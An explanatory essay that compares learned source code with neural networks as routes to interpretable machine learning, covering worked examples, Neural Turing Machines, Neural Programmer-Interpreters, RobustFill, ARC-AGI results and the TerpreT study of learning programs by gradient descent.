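# Readable Programs as a Route to Interpretable Machine Learning

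## What a readable program is and what it is compared with

Machine learning uses example data to produce a model, a rule that can classify an image, continue a sentence or choose a move in a game. In most current systems the model is a neural network, a large arithmetic formula whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The resulting network often works very well, but the people who trained it usually cannot explain how. Interpretable machine learning tries to make models understandable to people. Much of the field examines networks after training, while a smaller branch has the learning system produce a program in source code that a person can read and edit. It remains an open question whether such programs are easier to interpret than networks, and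 if so, for which readers, up to what size and with how much loss of performance.

### One rule written three ways

Take the rule "at least two of three inputs are 1". With inputs a, b and c, each of them 0 or 1, the source code is short:

`a + b + c >= 2`

An artificial neuron can compute the same rule. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. With weights of 1, 1 and 1 and a bias of -1.5, two ones make a total of 0.5 and a single one makes -0.5, so the neuron is right on every input. This is a neural network, and it is about as easy to read as the code. In the early days of the field, all networks were like this. McCulloch and Pitts wrote every connection by hand, as *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026)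 recounts.

Now let training find the weights, in a network with a hidden layer, that is, a row of neurons between the inputs and the output. Suppose it ends with these:

`h1 = max(0, -1.3a - 1.2b - 1.4c + 2.7)`
`h2 = max(0, 0.8a + 0.9b + 0.7c - 1.1)`
`output 1 if -1.7*h1 + 2.2*h2 + 0.9 > 0`

The eleven numbers give the right answer on all eight possible inputs, which a reader can check by hand. Seeing why they work takes longer. The unit h1 is large when fewer than two inputs are 1 and close to zero otherwise, while h2 is above zero only when two or more inputs are 1. The two units carry much the same information, and the network would still be right on all eight inputs without h2. It is therefore unclear from the weights whether the network detects enough ones or a shortage of them.

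These weights are invented, but the same ambiguity occurs in trained networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logic gates and kept them small enough to list their circuits. A circuit is a part of the network that is enough to produce the behaviour. In one network, which had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exactly one of two inputs is 1", they found 85 circuits that did the job perfectly and an average of 535.8 ways to read each circuit as a sequence of logic gates. When they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number. The problem may also be milder in large models, though nobody has shown that it is. Source code does not have this problem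 in the same form, because the text on the page is what the computer executes.

Even small trained networks can be hard to read. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) posted *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny trained networks. Several of them find the position of the second-largest number in a list, which takes a line or two of ordinary code. ARC's researchers believed they more or less fully understood one with 32 parameters (the numbers set by training, all of them weights in this case). They had not reached that understanding of one with 432, despite substantial effort. By their strict standard, an explanation must let them estimate the network's accuracy from its weights about as well as they could by running it on random samples.

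But size is only part of it. Mehta and colleagues had an agent built on a large language model write network weights directly, with no training allowed. On 13 algorithmic tasks, the smallest fully accurate networks had a median of 166 parameters. The one for greatest common divisors repeats a block of three units a thousand times, and each pass carries out one subtraction step of Euclid's algorithm. To test readability, they had the language model describe each network in at most 200 words and a fresh session rebuild it from the description. All the rebuilt algorithmic networks were fully accurate, and the rebuilt networks for language tasks, with around 190,000 parameters, lost only about 1.4 percentage points. Because the reader was a language model, the result is weak evidence about human readers, but it does suggest that a weight is much easier to explain when its author chose it for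 a reason.

A program's length also depends on its language's vocabulary. `a + b + c >= 2` is short because the language has addition and comparison. With only "and" and "or", the rule becomes `(a and b) or (a and c) or (b and c)`, which is tolerable, but "at least five of nine" written the same way needs 126 clauses. A domain-specific language is a small programming language built for one kind of task, and its designer decides in advance which ideas will be short, long or impossible to write.

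Towell and Shavlik ran into this problem in the early 1990s, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*. Their worked example is a unit with seven inputs, three with weights close to 6 and four with weights close to 1, whose total must exceed 10.9. Their method groups similar weights and replaces each with the group's average. It then drops the light group, because one heavy input plus all four light ones comes only to about 10.5. What remains is "if 2 of {A C F} then Z", the three-input rule again. An earlier method could not write rules in the form "N of these M", and it tended to produce repetitive rules that were hard to interpret. The letters also needed meanings. Towell and Shavlik had built their networks from existing rules, so every unit began with a name, and they assumed that training would not change what the name stood for. They wrote that the method does not carry over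 to networks configured at random.

### Learning that outputs code and learning that does not

Program synthesis is learning whose output is source code. In neural program induction a network carries out the computation itself and never outputs any code. The words are slippery, and *Type-driven Neural Programming by Example* (2020) complains of competing definitions in which each field claims to contain the other. The distinction itself is clear enough in an example from Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017), in *RobustFill*. A spreadsheet user has typed "jan" next to January, "feb" next to February and "mar" next to March, and wants the rest of the column filled in. A synthesis network reads the three pairs and outputs a program:

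`ToCase(Lower, SubStr(1,3))`

The program takes the first three characters and puts them in lower case. An induction network reads the same pairs together with "April" and outputs "apr", one character at a time.

Both may be right about April, but only the program can be run on January, February and March to see whether it reproduces what the user typed. If it fails, the system can discard it and look for another. On 205 tasks from real spreadsheets, the synthesis network solved 92% and did better than a comparable induction network, although Devlin and colleagues stressed that the ranking depends heavily on the measure and the use. A program can also fit every example and still be wrong, as `a + b + c == 2` does if the examples of the three-input rule leave out the case 1, 1, 1. A reader may well notice the double equals sign. Induction produces no code in which a reader could find such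 an error, which is why *Neuro-Symbolic Program Synthesis* (2016) counted the difficulty of interpreting or verifying the learned mapping among the weaknesses of induction.

### From a mixture of programs to a single one

Gradient descent works by making small adjustments, but there is no program halfway between `>= 1` and `>= 2`. Continuous relaxation avoids this problem by replacing the discrete choice with a weighted mixture of the options. Suppose the program has the form `a + b + c >= k`, where k is 1, 2 or 3. The relaxed program runs all three versions and averages their outputs, starting with a weight of one third on each. On the input 1, 1, 0, the average is two thirds because the version with k = 3 outputs 0. The correct output is 1, so training reduces the weight on k = 3. On 1, 0, 0, the average is one third but the correct output is 0, so training reduces the weight on k = 1.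 After enough steps, almost all the weight is on k = 2. Finally, discretisation keeps only the option with the most weight and prints the code.

It can go wrong, for example if training stops with weights of 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40 on k = 1, 2 and 3. The averages for inputs with zero, one, two and three 1s are then 0, 0.45, 0.60 and 1. Rounding these to the nearest whole number gives the right answer on all eight inputs, even though the mixture isn't close to any program in the language. But the option with the largest weight is k = 1, "at least one", which is wrong on three of the eight.

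One remedy is to harden the choices during training. In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) train networks whose internal states start as a blend of a smooth curve and an abrupt step. Over the first 20,000 updates, the blend shifts until only the step is left, and every later check uses the step alone.

### Four things "interpretable" can mean

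In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and asked them to define the term whenever they made that claim. Four meanings of the term matter for programs, and a model can be interpretable in one sense without being interpretable in the others.

A reader may be able to predict the output, which Lipton calls simulatability. The strict test is whether a person, given the inputs and parameters, can work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The code for the three-input rule passes, and so does the eleven-number network, though it takes longer. Because the test depends on size, Lipton denied that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable by nature. A very deep decision tree may be harder to grasp than a compact neural network. A tree can also have thousands of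 branches while any one prediction follows a single short path, so each prediction is easy to work through but the whole tree is too large to keep in mind. Programs with loops often have the opposite problem, because a few lines of code can take a very long time to execute.

A reader may also be able to follow each part of a model. This property, decomposability, requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. The single neuron meets this requirement because each weight of 1 is one vote, but the -1.3 in the hidden layer does not, at least not by itself. Lipton points out that the inputs must be meaningful too, which rules out models built on anonymous features, and that even a simple weight can mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age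 or immune deficiency. Lipton's further category, algorithmic transparency, covers whether one understands the training procedure. It matters less for the finished program, though *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models under all three categories.

A reader also needs grounding, the link between a variable and the thing in the world it stands for. Olah remarks in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that a line such as y = x + 5 means nothing until one knows what x and y are. The three-input rule is a sensible fire alarm if a, b and c are smoke detectors, but a bad one if c is the light that reports a broken detector. A reader who can predict every output still won't notice the problem without knowing what c is. Good names tell the reader what the variables stand for, but bad names mislead, which is why labels chosen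 by a machine are disputed.

Finally, software may be able to check properties of the model even if nobody understands it. For the three-input rule, one might want a guarantee that switching an input from 0 to 1 never turns the output off. A computer can check this for any of the three versions by trying all eight possible combinations of inputs. When inputs can be of any size, a guarantee requires a proof. Hara and Watanabe extract a logical formula from each trained network and try to prove that it agrees with the intended rule on every family tree or graph of the declared kind. The proof succeeded in 74 of 100 attempts on their main tasks. For the relation "sister", one of their auxiliary tasks, six of ten runs made no errors on held-out data, but only one of the ten passed the proof. A perfect test score was therefore much weaker than a guarantee. The method requires someone to write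 down the intended rule beforehand, which nobody can do in most uses of machine learning.

### The case for programs, and a doubt

The strongest argument for programs is that programmers already have ways to understand them. Control flow is explicit, since an "if" statement shows which condition leads to which branch. A reader needs to understand a function only once, however often the program calls it. A debugger can pause the run at any line and show the value of every variable. Chaudhuri, in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, a survey of methods that combine neural networks with code, adds that a short program in a well-chosen language can express computations that the small linear models and shallow trees usually called interpretable cannot. Code is also easier to verify formally. Verification works efficiently on programs that are small or that divide into parts one can verify separately.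 According to Chaudhuri, neural networks are neither, so only fairly small ones have been verified.

Chaudhuri's example is a learned program that recognises when one laboratory mouse is sniffing another. It is right 87% of the time, only slightly less often than a neural network on the same task, which is right 89% of the time. Roughly, the program classifies the behaviour as a sniff if the mice are close together, and otherwise classifies it as a sniff if their accelerations are similar. This English version helps readers understand how the program decides, but it leaves out nine fitted constants. The program is as readable as it is because its designers supplied building blocks already named for distance and acceleration.

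One doubt about contrasting programs with neural networks is that a network is a program too. Olah compares its weights to a compiled binary, the string of machine instructions that a computer runs and almost nobody reads, and its architecture to the machine that runs the binary. On this view, programs and networks differ only in the language they are written in. A network's language has no names or comments, but a program written badly enough would be just as hard to read. Reverse engineers do eventually make sense of large binaries, so perhaps others can do the same for networks. But Olah points out a weakness in the analogy in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. A binary was compiled from source code, while a neural network never had any, so people who study a trained network can only hope that a readable version exists, whereas those who take apart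 a binary know that one did.

Some sceptics go further and argue that the task itself makes a model hard to read. They say a model that can discuss anything people write about must contain an enormous amount of knowledge, so it would be hard to read even in Python. That seems likely for large language models. But it does not explain why ARC's 432-parameter model is hard to read, because finding the second-largest number in a list is simple enough that anyone who has learned a little programming can read the code for it.

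## Neural Turing Machines and Neural Programmer-Interpreters

A neural network can learn to sort a list or add two long numbers without producing any code. In the mid-2010s, several groups tried to make this kind of neural program induction more dependable by giving networks parts of a computer, such as a memory or a way to call subroutines. Researchers could then follow a run step by step by watching the network use its memory or printing the list of subroutines it called, but they still could not print the program itself.

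### A network with a memory

In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) connected a network to a memory with 128 locations, each holding 20 numbers. At every step the network, or controller, receives the next input and whatever it last read from memory. It produces an output and sets the positions of a read head and a write head. An ordinary computer reads from exactly one address. This machine relaxes that to a continuous choice, in which each head spreads a total weight of 1 over all the locations, ideally with nearly all of it on one.

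The weights come about in four stages. The controller outputs a key, and locations whose contents resemble the key get more weight. It blends these weights with the ones from the previous step, in a proportion it also outputs. It can then shift the result to neighbouring locations, which lets it go through the memory in order. Finally it sharpens the weights by raising each to a power and rescaling them to add up to 1. If w(i) is the weight on location i and M(i) is what the location holds, reading and writing work like this:

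`read = sum over all i of w(i) * M(i)`

`new M(i) = M(i) * (1 - w(i) * erase) + w(i) * add`

Suppose three locations hold the numbers 5, 2 and 9, and the head should be on the middle one, but a slightly blurred shift has left it with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. It reads 0.5 + 1.6 + 0.9 = 3.0 instead of 2. Squaring and rescaling the weights gives about 0.015, 0.970 and 0.015, and the head then reads 2.15. If the controller now tries to replace the 2 with a 7, using an erase value of 1 and an add value of 7, the memory ends up with 5.03, 6.85 and 8.97. All of these steps are smooth arithmetic, so gradient descent can train the whole machine from inputs and correct outputs. But the weights are not discretised at the end of training, so the machine keeps using weighted mixtures, and small errors like these can build up.

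In the simplest test, Graves and colleagues trained the machine to repeat sequences of up to 20 random eight-bit vectors. It then copied sequences of 30 and 50 with very few mistakes. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard network that keeps a running summary of a sequence in its hidden state, quickly got worse beyond 20. At length 120, the machine wrote one vector twice, which pushed everything after it back by one place.

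Plots of the memory show how the machine copied. During the input, the write head's weight is concentrated on one location and moves along by one with each vector. During the output, the read head visits the same locations in the same order. From these plots, the researchers wrote a dozen lines of pseudocode that go to a start location, store each vector and move on by one, return to the start when the input ends, then read everything back. They remarked that a human programmer would do essentially the same. The pseudocode is easy to read, but it is their interpretation, and the machine never runs it. It also has no step that would write a vector twice, so it doesn't describe what happened at length 120.

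Other tasks took more investigation. In one, the machine received a list of items, then one of those items again, and had to return the item that came next. It seemed to jump straight to the right place. The researchers found that it stored a compressed summary after each item, looked up the summary of the queried item and moved on by one location. For sorting, they guessed that an item's priority determined where the machine stored it, and a linear formula closely predicted the storage locations. They also noted that the machine is usually easier to interpret when the controller has no hidden state, because intermediate results then have to go through the memory, where people can see them.

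*Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) reported that people had still used Neural Turing Machines only on simple datasets for algorithmic tasks, and that training was slow and unstable.

### A network that calls subprograms

In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, Reed and de Freitas (2015) gave a network a library of subprograms. Each subprogram is an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, stored with a shorter key for finding it. A single LSTM runs all of them. At each step it receives the current subprogram's embedding, the arguments of the call and a view of the workspace, for example the four digits under four pointers on a scratch pad. It outputs a key, arguments for the next call and the probability that the current subprogram is finished. The system calls the subprogram whose stored key matches best, and returns to the caller once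 the probability passes 0.5. During a call, it keeps the caller's hidden state on a stack, as in an ordinary programming language.

The network does not discover the algorithm by itself. Reed and de Freitas trained it on execution traces, which list every correct call for a given input, so somebody had already chosen the algorithm, divided it into subprograms and named them. After training, the network produces traces of its own. This is how it adds the last column of 96 + 125, with the lowest-level actions relabelled by the researchers and the pointer movements inside LSHIFT left out:

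```
ADD
  ADD1
    WRITE OUT 1
    CARRY
      PTR CARRY LEFT
      WRITE CARRY 1
      PTR CARRY RIGHT
  LSHIFT
```

Anyone who learned addition at school can follow this trace. Six and five make eleven, so the network writes a 1, carries a 1 and moves left. It carries again in the second column but not in the third, where the total is 2. Yet the trace doesn't state the condition for carrying, which source code would put in an "if" statement. The condition is somewhere in the LSTM's weights, and a reader can only guess it from enough examples. The makers of TerpreT, a language for learning source code by gradient descent, objected to such models partly for this reason.

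The traces helped the network a lot. It learned to sort arrays of 20 single-digit numbers almost perfectly from 8 examples, while a plain LSTM needed more than 250. After training on arrays of up to 20 numbers, it could sort arrays of up to about 60, while the plain LSTM failed beyond 25. From 60 on, the network moved its pointers across the array for the wrong number of steps, which Reed and de Freitas attributed to trouble with counting. Addition worked at every length they tried, up to 3,000 digits.

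The library was also more modular than weights usually are. A single network learned 21 subprograms for addition, sorting and turning a 3D model of a car to face the camera. The researchers then froze the network and trained only two new embeddings to add a subprogram that finds the largest number in an array by sorting it and moving to the right-hand end. The new subprogram was right every time, and performance on the older tasks did not drop.

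### What recursion changed

In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) suspected that the hidden state picked up irrelevant facts, such as the length of the training inputs. They kept the architecture and rewrote the traces so that subprograms call themselves. ADD adds one column, moves left and calls ADD again. Each call starts with a blank hidden state, so the network has no record of the columns it has added, and the rest of a long sum looks the same as a short one.

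Recursion let the network sort much longer arrays than those it was trained on. The network learned bubble sort from 100 traces of arrays with at most two numbers. Without recursion, it sorted only 6.7% of arrays with three numbers and none with eight. With one of the three possible recursive calls, it sorted 23% at length three and still none at length eight. With all three, it sorted every array tested, up to length 90. For quicksort, the training data was four traces from arrays of length five. The version without recursion was still perfect at length seven, but fell to 20% at length 22 and failed completely at length 70, while the recursive version made no errors. For addition, both versions worked on numbers of up to 5,000 digits, and recursion made a difference only when the training data was cut to five one-digit sums.

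Recursion also made it possible to prove a network correct. A recursive call runs for a limited number of steps and depends on a limited number of things, such as two neighbouring columns of digits, so only finitely many situations need checking. If the network takes the right step in all of them, it is right on inputs of any length. For addition, the check took 20,181 test sums, assuming both numbers have the same number of digits and no leading zeros. For quicksort, one well-chosen array of ten numbers was enough. All four networks that were checked passed.

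These proofs depend on how much the designers limit the network's input. For bubble sort, Cai and colleagues stopped showing the network the two numbers under its pointers and told it only which was larger, because the original version had too many cases to check. They wrote that the method would not work for inputs like images or speech, where the cases could be endless. The procedure also requires an existing correct program to compare the network with. When the check succeeds, the network takes the same steps as that program on every valid input, so anyone who wants to understand the network can read the program instead. This gives a perfectly faithful description of a neural network, which is rare, but only for algorithms that did not need to be learned.

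### Spreadsheets, with and without typing errors

These systems needed new training for every new algorithm. The two networks that Devlin and colleagues compared in RobustFill had to work out a new task from four examples, and the comparison was close to a controlled one. The researchers sampled random programs from their domain-specific language, ran them on random text and trained both networks on the results. The architectures were nearly the same. On the 205 real spreadsheet tasks, a system got credit only if all six remaining answers were right. Synthesis scored 81% and induction 53%. (The 92% reported for synthesis came from a stronger network and a wider search.)

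Most of the gap arose because the system could check programs. When the synthesis network could propose only one program, it did about as well as the induction network. Reaching 81% required up to 100 proposals. More proposals did not help the induction network, whose answers the system could not check.

Induction got 33% of the tasks partly right, compared with fewer than 10% for synthesis, because a wrong program tends to be wrong on most rows. The lead of synthesis shrank to 10 points when single answers were counted instead of whole tasks. Devlin and colleagues suggested that someone who fills in a whole column at once may prefer synthesis, while induction may suit software that suggests one cell at a time.

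They also added random typing errors to the examples. Both kinds of network lost about two percentage points for each wrong character. Excel's FlashFill, which searches for programs with hand-written rules, scored 92% on clean examples but hardly worked at all with one or two errors. FlashFill and the synthesis network both output programs, so that doesn't explain why the network was more robust. The network had seen errors in training, and its system accepted the program that best fit the noisy examples, while FlashFill needed an exact match.

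### Coloured grids

The result looks different when the tasks are harder to put into code. In François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained two copies of the same language model on the same puzzles, one to write Python programs and the other to write the answer grid. Confusingly, they call the first approach "induction", although it is program synthesis, and the second "transduction", although Devlin and colleagues called it induction.

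The training puzzles came from 100 to 160 Python programs written by people, which a language model recombined into as many as 400,000 new ones. In the first experiments the two models solved about the same number of puzzles, but mostly different ones. This pattern held when the researchers retrained the models from different random starting points, so it was not luck. Programs were better at counting and at combining several ideas, and direct answers were better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. Code has trouble with these judgements because a program needs an exact definition of a roughly horizontal shape, which people recognise at once.

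With larger training sets, synthesis solved 38% of 400 validation puzzles after writing 20,000 programs for each. Direct answers, with some extra training on each puzzle's own examples, solved 43%. Using a program when one fitted the examples and a direct answer otherwise solved 56.75%, close to the human average of 60.2%. About 9% of the programs that fitted all the examples still gave a wrong answer. Synthesis also depended heavily on computing power. In a version limited to a few hundred programs per puzzle, it solved only 4% of the competition's private puzzles, while direct answers solved 18%. The organisers' report *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) found the same pattern across that year's competition. The best systems using one approach scored around 40%, and all the top scores came from combining approaches.

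For 2025 the organisers used a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. The winning entry, a model trained further on each puzzle, scored only 24%. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe most of that year's progress as refinement loops, in which a system repeatedly improves a candidate solution using feedback. Depending on the entry, the candidate is Python code, instructions in English or a set of weights, which they also call a program. One entry of the last kind, with 76,000 parameters, learned each puzzle from scratch and solved 20% of the older set. A person can read the solution only if it is in code or English.

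A year later the scores were far higher. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and the best reached 91.25%. At least one of the top-ranked systems writes code. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes language-model agents that write and test programs in separate workspaces. They scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. For the newer ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games with unstated rules, the agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. A reader can learn much more from these programs and files than from a memory plot. But in the ARC-AGI-2 system another agent inspects the solutions and can revise the answers, so the program may not fully account for the final grid. The programs also come from a language model with 176 billion parameters, and it is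 still no easier to tell why the model tries one rule before another.

### Exact programs inside transformers

A separate line of work builds a known program into a network, usually a transformer, the type behind today's language models. In 2023, *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* set out weights that make a transformer act as a simple computer when its output is fed back in as input. The input holds both the instructions and the data, like a punchcard. Tzamos (2026) and others at the company Percepta took up the idea in *Can LLMs Be Computers?* because language models that solve research-level mathematics could still fail at long multiplications without outside tools. Their transformer runs WebAssembly, a low-level code that web browsers execute. According to *Loom* (2026), which presents a similar machine, the Percepta transformer has only seven layers.

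Such a machine needs to fetch exactly the right value from memory, which the blurred heads of a Neural Turing Machine could not guarantee. A transformer looks things up by multiplying a query with the key of each stored item to get a score, and the item with the highest score gets the most weight. @austegard.com explains in *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* that Percepta places the keys on a parabola. For instance, address j can have the key (2j, -j²). A query for address i is then (i, 1), and the score is 2ij - j², which equals i² - (i - j)² and is highest when j is i. For address 5, the correct key scores 25 and its neighbours score 24, so a machine that takes only the item with the highest score always gets the right one. The parabola also lets the machine find that item without comparing every key, which makes runs of millions of steps practical.

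By November 2026, people were building such machinery into existing language models. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists two processors, a parallel processor and a file system, all inside versions of the Qwen model. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) acknowledges that calling an ordinary Python interpreter is simpler when possible. The argument for building the program into the model is that the model remains a single file, works where outside code is forbidden and does not have to stop in the middle of a sentence.

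This makes the calculation reliable, but it does not make the network readable. In *Loom* the weights are the same whatever program is running, so someone who studied them would learn how the computer works but nothing about the program. The program is in the input, where it is as readable as it would be anywhere else. Compilers produce most WebAssembly, and few people would want to read it, let alone a record of a million steps.

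Even when a program is in a network's weights, a reader needs the source. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) used Tracr, which compiles programs in a small language called RASP into transformer weights, to compile two programs that find an "a" followed by a "b". One tests for the pair with a single rule. The other checks separately whether the previous letter is "a" and the current one is "b", then combines the results. The two transformers agreed at all 98 positions across every sequence of up to four letters, so nobody could tell from these outputs which program each one contained.

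Weights written on purpose are easier to check. *Spec2Weights* (2026) has a language model write Python code that builds a network from a description in plain language. The resulting weights are small whole numbers or short binary fractions, so formal verification takes little computation. But exactness doesn't guarantee that a network is simple inside. *LM2* trains a small language model under constraints that allow an exact copy of its calculations inside a larger one, but the small model is still a trained network without source code.

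## TerpreT and the learning of source code by gradient descent

Gradient descent can train a Neural Turing Machine, but the training doesn't produce source code. In *TERPRET* (2016), Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues at Microsoft Research asked whether the same kind of training could find a program that prints as code, with loops and if-statements, and whether it would do better than the search tools that programming-language researchers already had. To compare the methods on equal terms, they designed TerpreT, a small language for describing program-learning problems. Gradient descent did clearly worse than the existing tools. Its failures matter for readability because the failed runs usually stopped at a mixture of programs that nobody could turn into source code.

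In a shorter version of the paper, Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2016) argued that learned source code, besides being something people can inspect and debug, has a better chance of working on inputs unlike its examples, because programming languages make it easy to express the algorithms people want to write. They saw no reason to expect this benefit for tasks such as classifying images, which programming languages were not designed for.

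### A machine with its program left blank

A TerpreT user writes an interpreter, which describes how some machine runs a program, and leaves the program itself blank. The blanks are called Params. Each Param is an unknown piece of source code and stays the same for every example. The values that the machine computes as it runs are called Vars. This is the smallest machine in the paper, with shorter names and the loop renumbered:

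```
rule = Param(2)[2, 2]
tape = Var(2)[5]

for t in range(2, 5):
    with tape[t-2] as a:
        with tape[t-1] as b:
            tape[t].set_to(rule[a, b])
```

The tape has five cells, each holding 0 or 1. The user supplies the first two. The machine fills in each later cell by looking up the two cells before it in a two-by-two table. The four bits in that table are the whole program, so there are only sixteen possible programs.

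Suppose the user gives an example in which the tape starts with 1, 0 and ends with 1. Eight of the sixteen tables produce that result. A second example, which starts with 0, 0 and ends with 0, leaves four. A third, which starts with 0, 1 and ends with 1, leaves one. That table writes a 0 after two 0s and a 1 after anything else, so a person could write it as `a or b`.

TerpreT keeps its language small so that it can translate one description for four very different methods. Every variable has a fixed list of possible values, and every loop has a fixed maximum length. Z3, a constraint solver, receives a list of logical conditions, such as that the third cell equals the table entry for the first two, and looks for bits that satisfy them all. Sketch, a tool that completes unfinished programs, receives the interpreter as code with holes in it. It proposes values for the holes and checks the completed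 program. If the program fails on a case, the next proposal must get that case right too. Integer linear programming expresses the problem as linear equations and inequalities whose unknowns must be 0 or 1. For gradient descent, TerpreT produces a differentiable interpreter, which runs a mixture of all the possible programs.

Users can also fill in some of the Params themselves and have the system learn the rest, much as in differentiable Forth, where a person writes most of the program.

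### Running the mixture

The gradient method is called forward marginals. A marginal is the set of probabilities for one variable considered alone, such as "0 with probability 0.3, 1 with probability 0.7". Every Param starts with random probabilities, and the interpreter passes probabilities forward where an ordinary interpreter would pass values. For a function f with two inputs, the rule is:

`P(y) = sum of P(x1) * P(x2) over all pairs with f(x1, x2) = y`

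If one bit is 1 with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.3, then "exactly one of them is 1" holds with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. At an if-statement, the interpreter runs all the branches and averages the results:

`P(y) = sum over all branches of P(branch) * P(y in that branch)`

The "with" lines in the automaton work as if-statements, with one branch for each value a cell can have. Suppose that, partway through training, the table writes a 1 with probability 0.2 after (0, 0), 0.6 after (0, 1), 0.7 after (1, 0) and 0.9 after (1, 1). If the tape starts with 1, 0, the third cell is 1 with probability 0.7. The fourth cell depends on the second cell, which is definitely 0, and the uncertain third cell, so it is 1 with probability 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48. The same averaging, over four cases, gives 0.675 for the last cell.

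That number is slightly off. The probabilities of the eight tables that end in 1 add up to 0.694. The method gets a different result because it multiplies the probabilities of the third and fourth cells as if they were independent, although the machine computed the fourth from the third. Tracking every such dependence would mean trying all the programs one by one, which gradient descent is supposed to avoid.

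Training then reduces the loss, which measures how much probability the machine gives to the right answers:

`loss = - sum over all observed outputs of log P(correct value)`

If the last cell should be 1, the loss here is -log 0.675, or about 0.39. The loss reaches zero only when every correct output has probability 1. If each Param then has all its probability on one value, the program can be printed.

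### The parity chain

To find out why training often fails to get that far, Gaunt and colleagues built a very simple puzzle with K bits arranged in a ring. The first bit is 0, and the examples show that every bit equals its neighbours, so all of them are 0.

Let m be the probability that some bit is 1, and suppose that training has already pushed its left neighbour to 0 and its right neighbour to 1. The bit matches the left one with probability 1 - m and the right one with probability m, so its part of the loss is:

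`-log(1 - m) - log(m)`

This comes to 2.41 at m = 0.1, 1.39 at m = 0.5 and 2.41 at m = 0.9. The lowest point is at m = 0.5, so the bit settles at half 0 and half 1, a value no program can contain.

A stretch of the ring can get stuck in this way, for example at 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0. The three 1s match, so changing only one would make it conflict with the next and raise the loss. All three would have to change together. This happens because the loss scores each pair separately. The probability that all the pairs match at once is the probability that every bit is 0, so increasing it would lead directly to the answer.

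To construct such a dead end, one can choose every second bit freely, then set each bit in between to the value of its neighbours if they agree and to 0.5 if they don't. Gaunt and colleagues proved that the gradient is zero at every arrangement of this kind, and that there are at least 2^((K-1)/2) of them for K bits, which is more than 10^19 for 128 bits.

Training does run into them. From 100 random starts, plain gradient descent solved the puzzle every time with four bits, 53% of the time with eight, 14% with sixteen, and never with 32 or more. The researchers added standard aids, such as random noise in the gradient and a bonus for staying undecided early on, and tried 100 combinations of settings. The best combination solved 70% of runs with 32 bits and 80% with 64, though they called the second figure an anomaly because the starting point hardly mattered with those settings. Averaged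 over all settings, the success rates were 4% and 1%. With 128 bits, no setting worked. A method that works from one bit to the next avoids this difficulty, and the three other back-ends solve these puzzles easily.

### Twelve tasks

The main comparison used four kinds of machine, with three tasks for each. One was a Turing machine, which moves along a tape and follows a table of rules, and another was a Boolean circuit, a sequence of logic gates. The other two could run loops and use memory.

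The Basic Block model, the more flexible of these, resembles the form compilers use internally to store programs. A program is a fixed number of blocks. Each block carries out one instruction, such as adding two registers or reading a memory cell, then jumps to one of two blocks depending on whether a chosen register is above zero. These jumps form every loop and branch. For each block, the learner has to fill in the instruction, the registers and both destinations.

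In the easiest Basic Block task, memory cell 0 holds a position in an array, the array itself starts in cell 1, and the program must copy the element at that position into cell 0. Both registers, r0 and r1, start at 0. Four blocks are enough:

```
block 1:  r1 = READ r0     then block 2
block 2:  r1 = INC r1      then block 3
block 3:  r1 = READ r1     then block 4
block 4:  WRITE r0 r1      then stop
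```

The program reads the position, adds 1 because the array starts one cell later, fetches the element and writes it to cell 0. A programmer can follow this fairly easily, but few would choose to write it. The register r1 holds a position, then an address, then an array element, and nothing in the code marks the change, so the reader has to work out what each variable stands for at each line. Even for this task, there are about 10^14 possible programs.

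The last machine, the Assembly model, can express the same programs. It moves to the next line unless the instruction is a jump, so most lines don't need to specify a destination.

The table gives the percentage of successful runs for gradient descent with the best settings found, and the time in seconds for the other methods. A dash means the method failed.

| Task | Gradient descent | Integer linear programming | Z3 | Sketch |
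|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine: invert all bits | 100% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Turing machine: put a zero in front | 100% | 17.0 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Turing machine: subtract one | 25% | 191.9 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Circuit: swap two bits if a third is 1 | – | 2.5 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Circuit: add three bits (full adder) | – | 38 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Circuit: add two 2-bit numbers | – | 13,076.5 | 174.4 | 355.4 |
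| Basic Block: fetch an array element | 50% | 98.0 | 14.4 | 4.3 |
| Basic Block: subtract one from each element | 5% | – | – | 559.1 |
| Basic Block: fetch a linked-list element | – | – | – | 5,493.0 |
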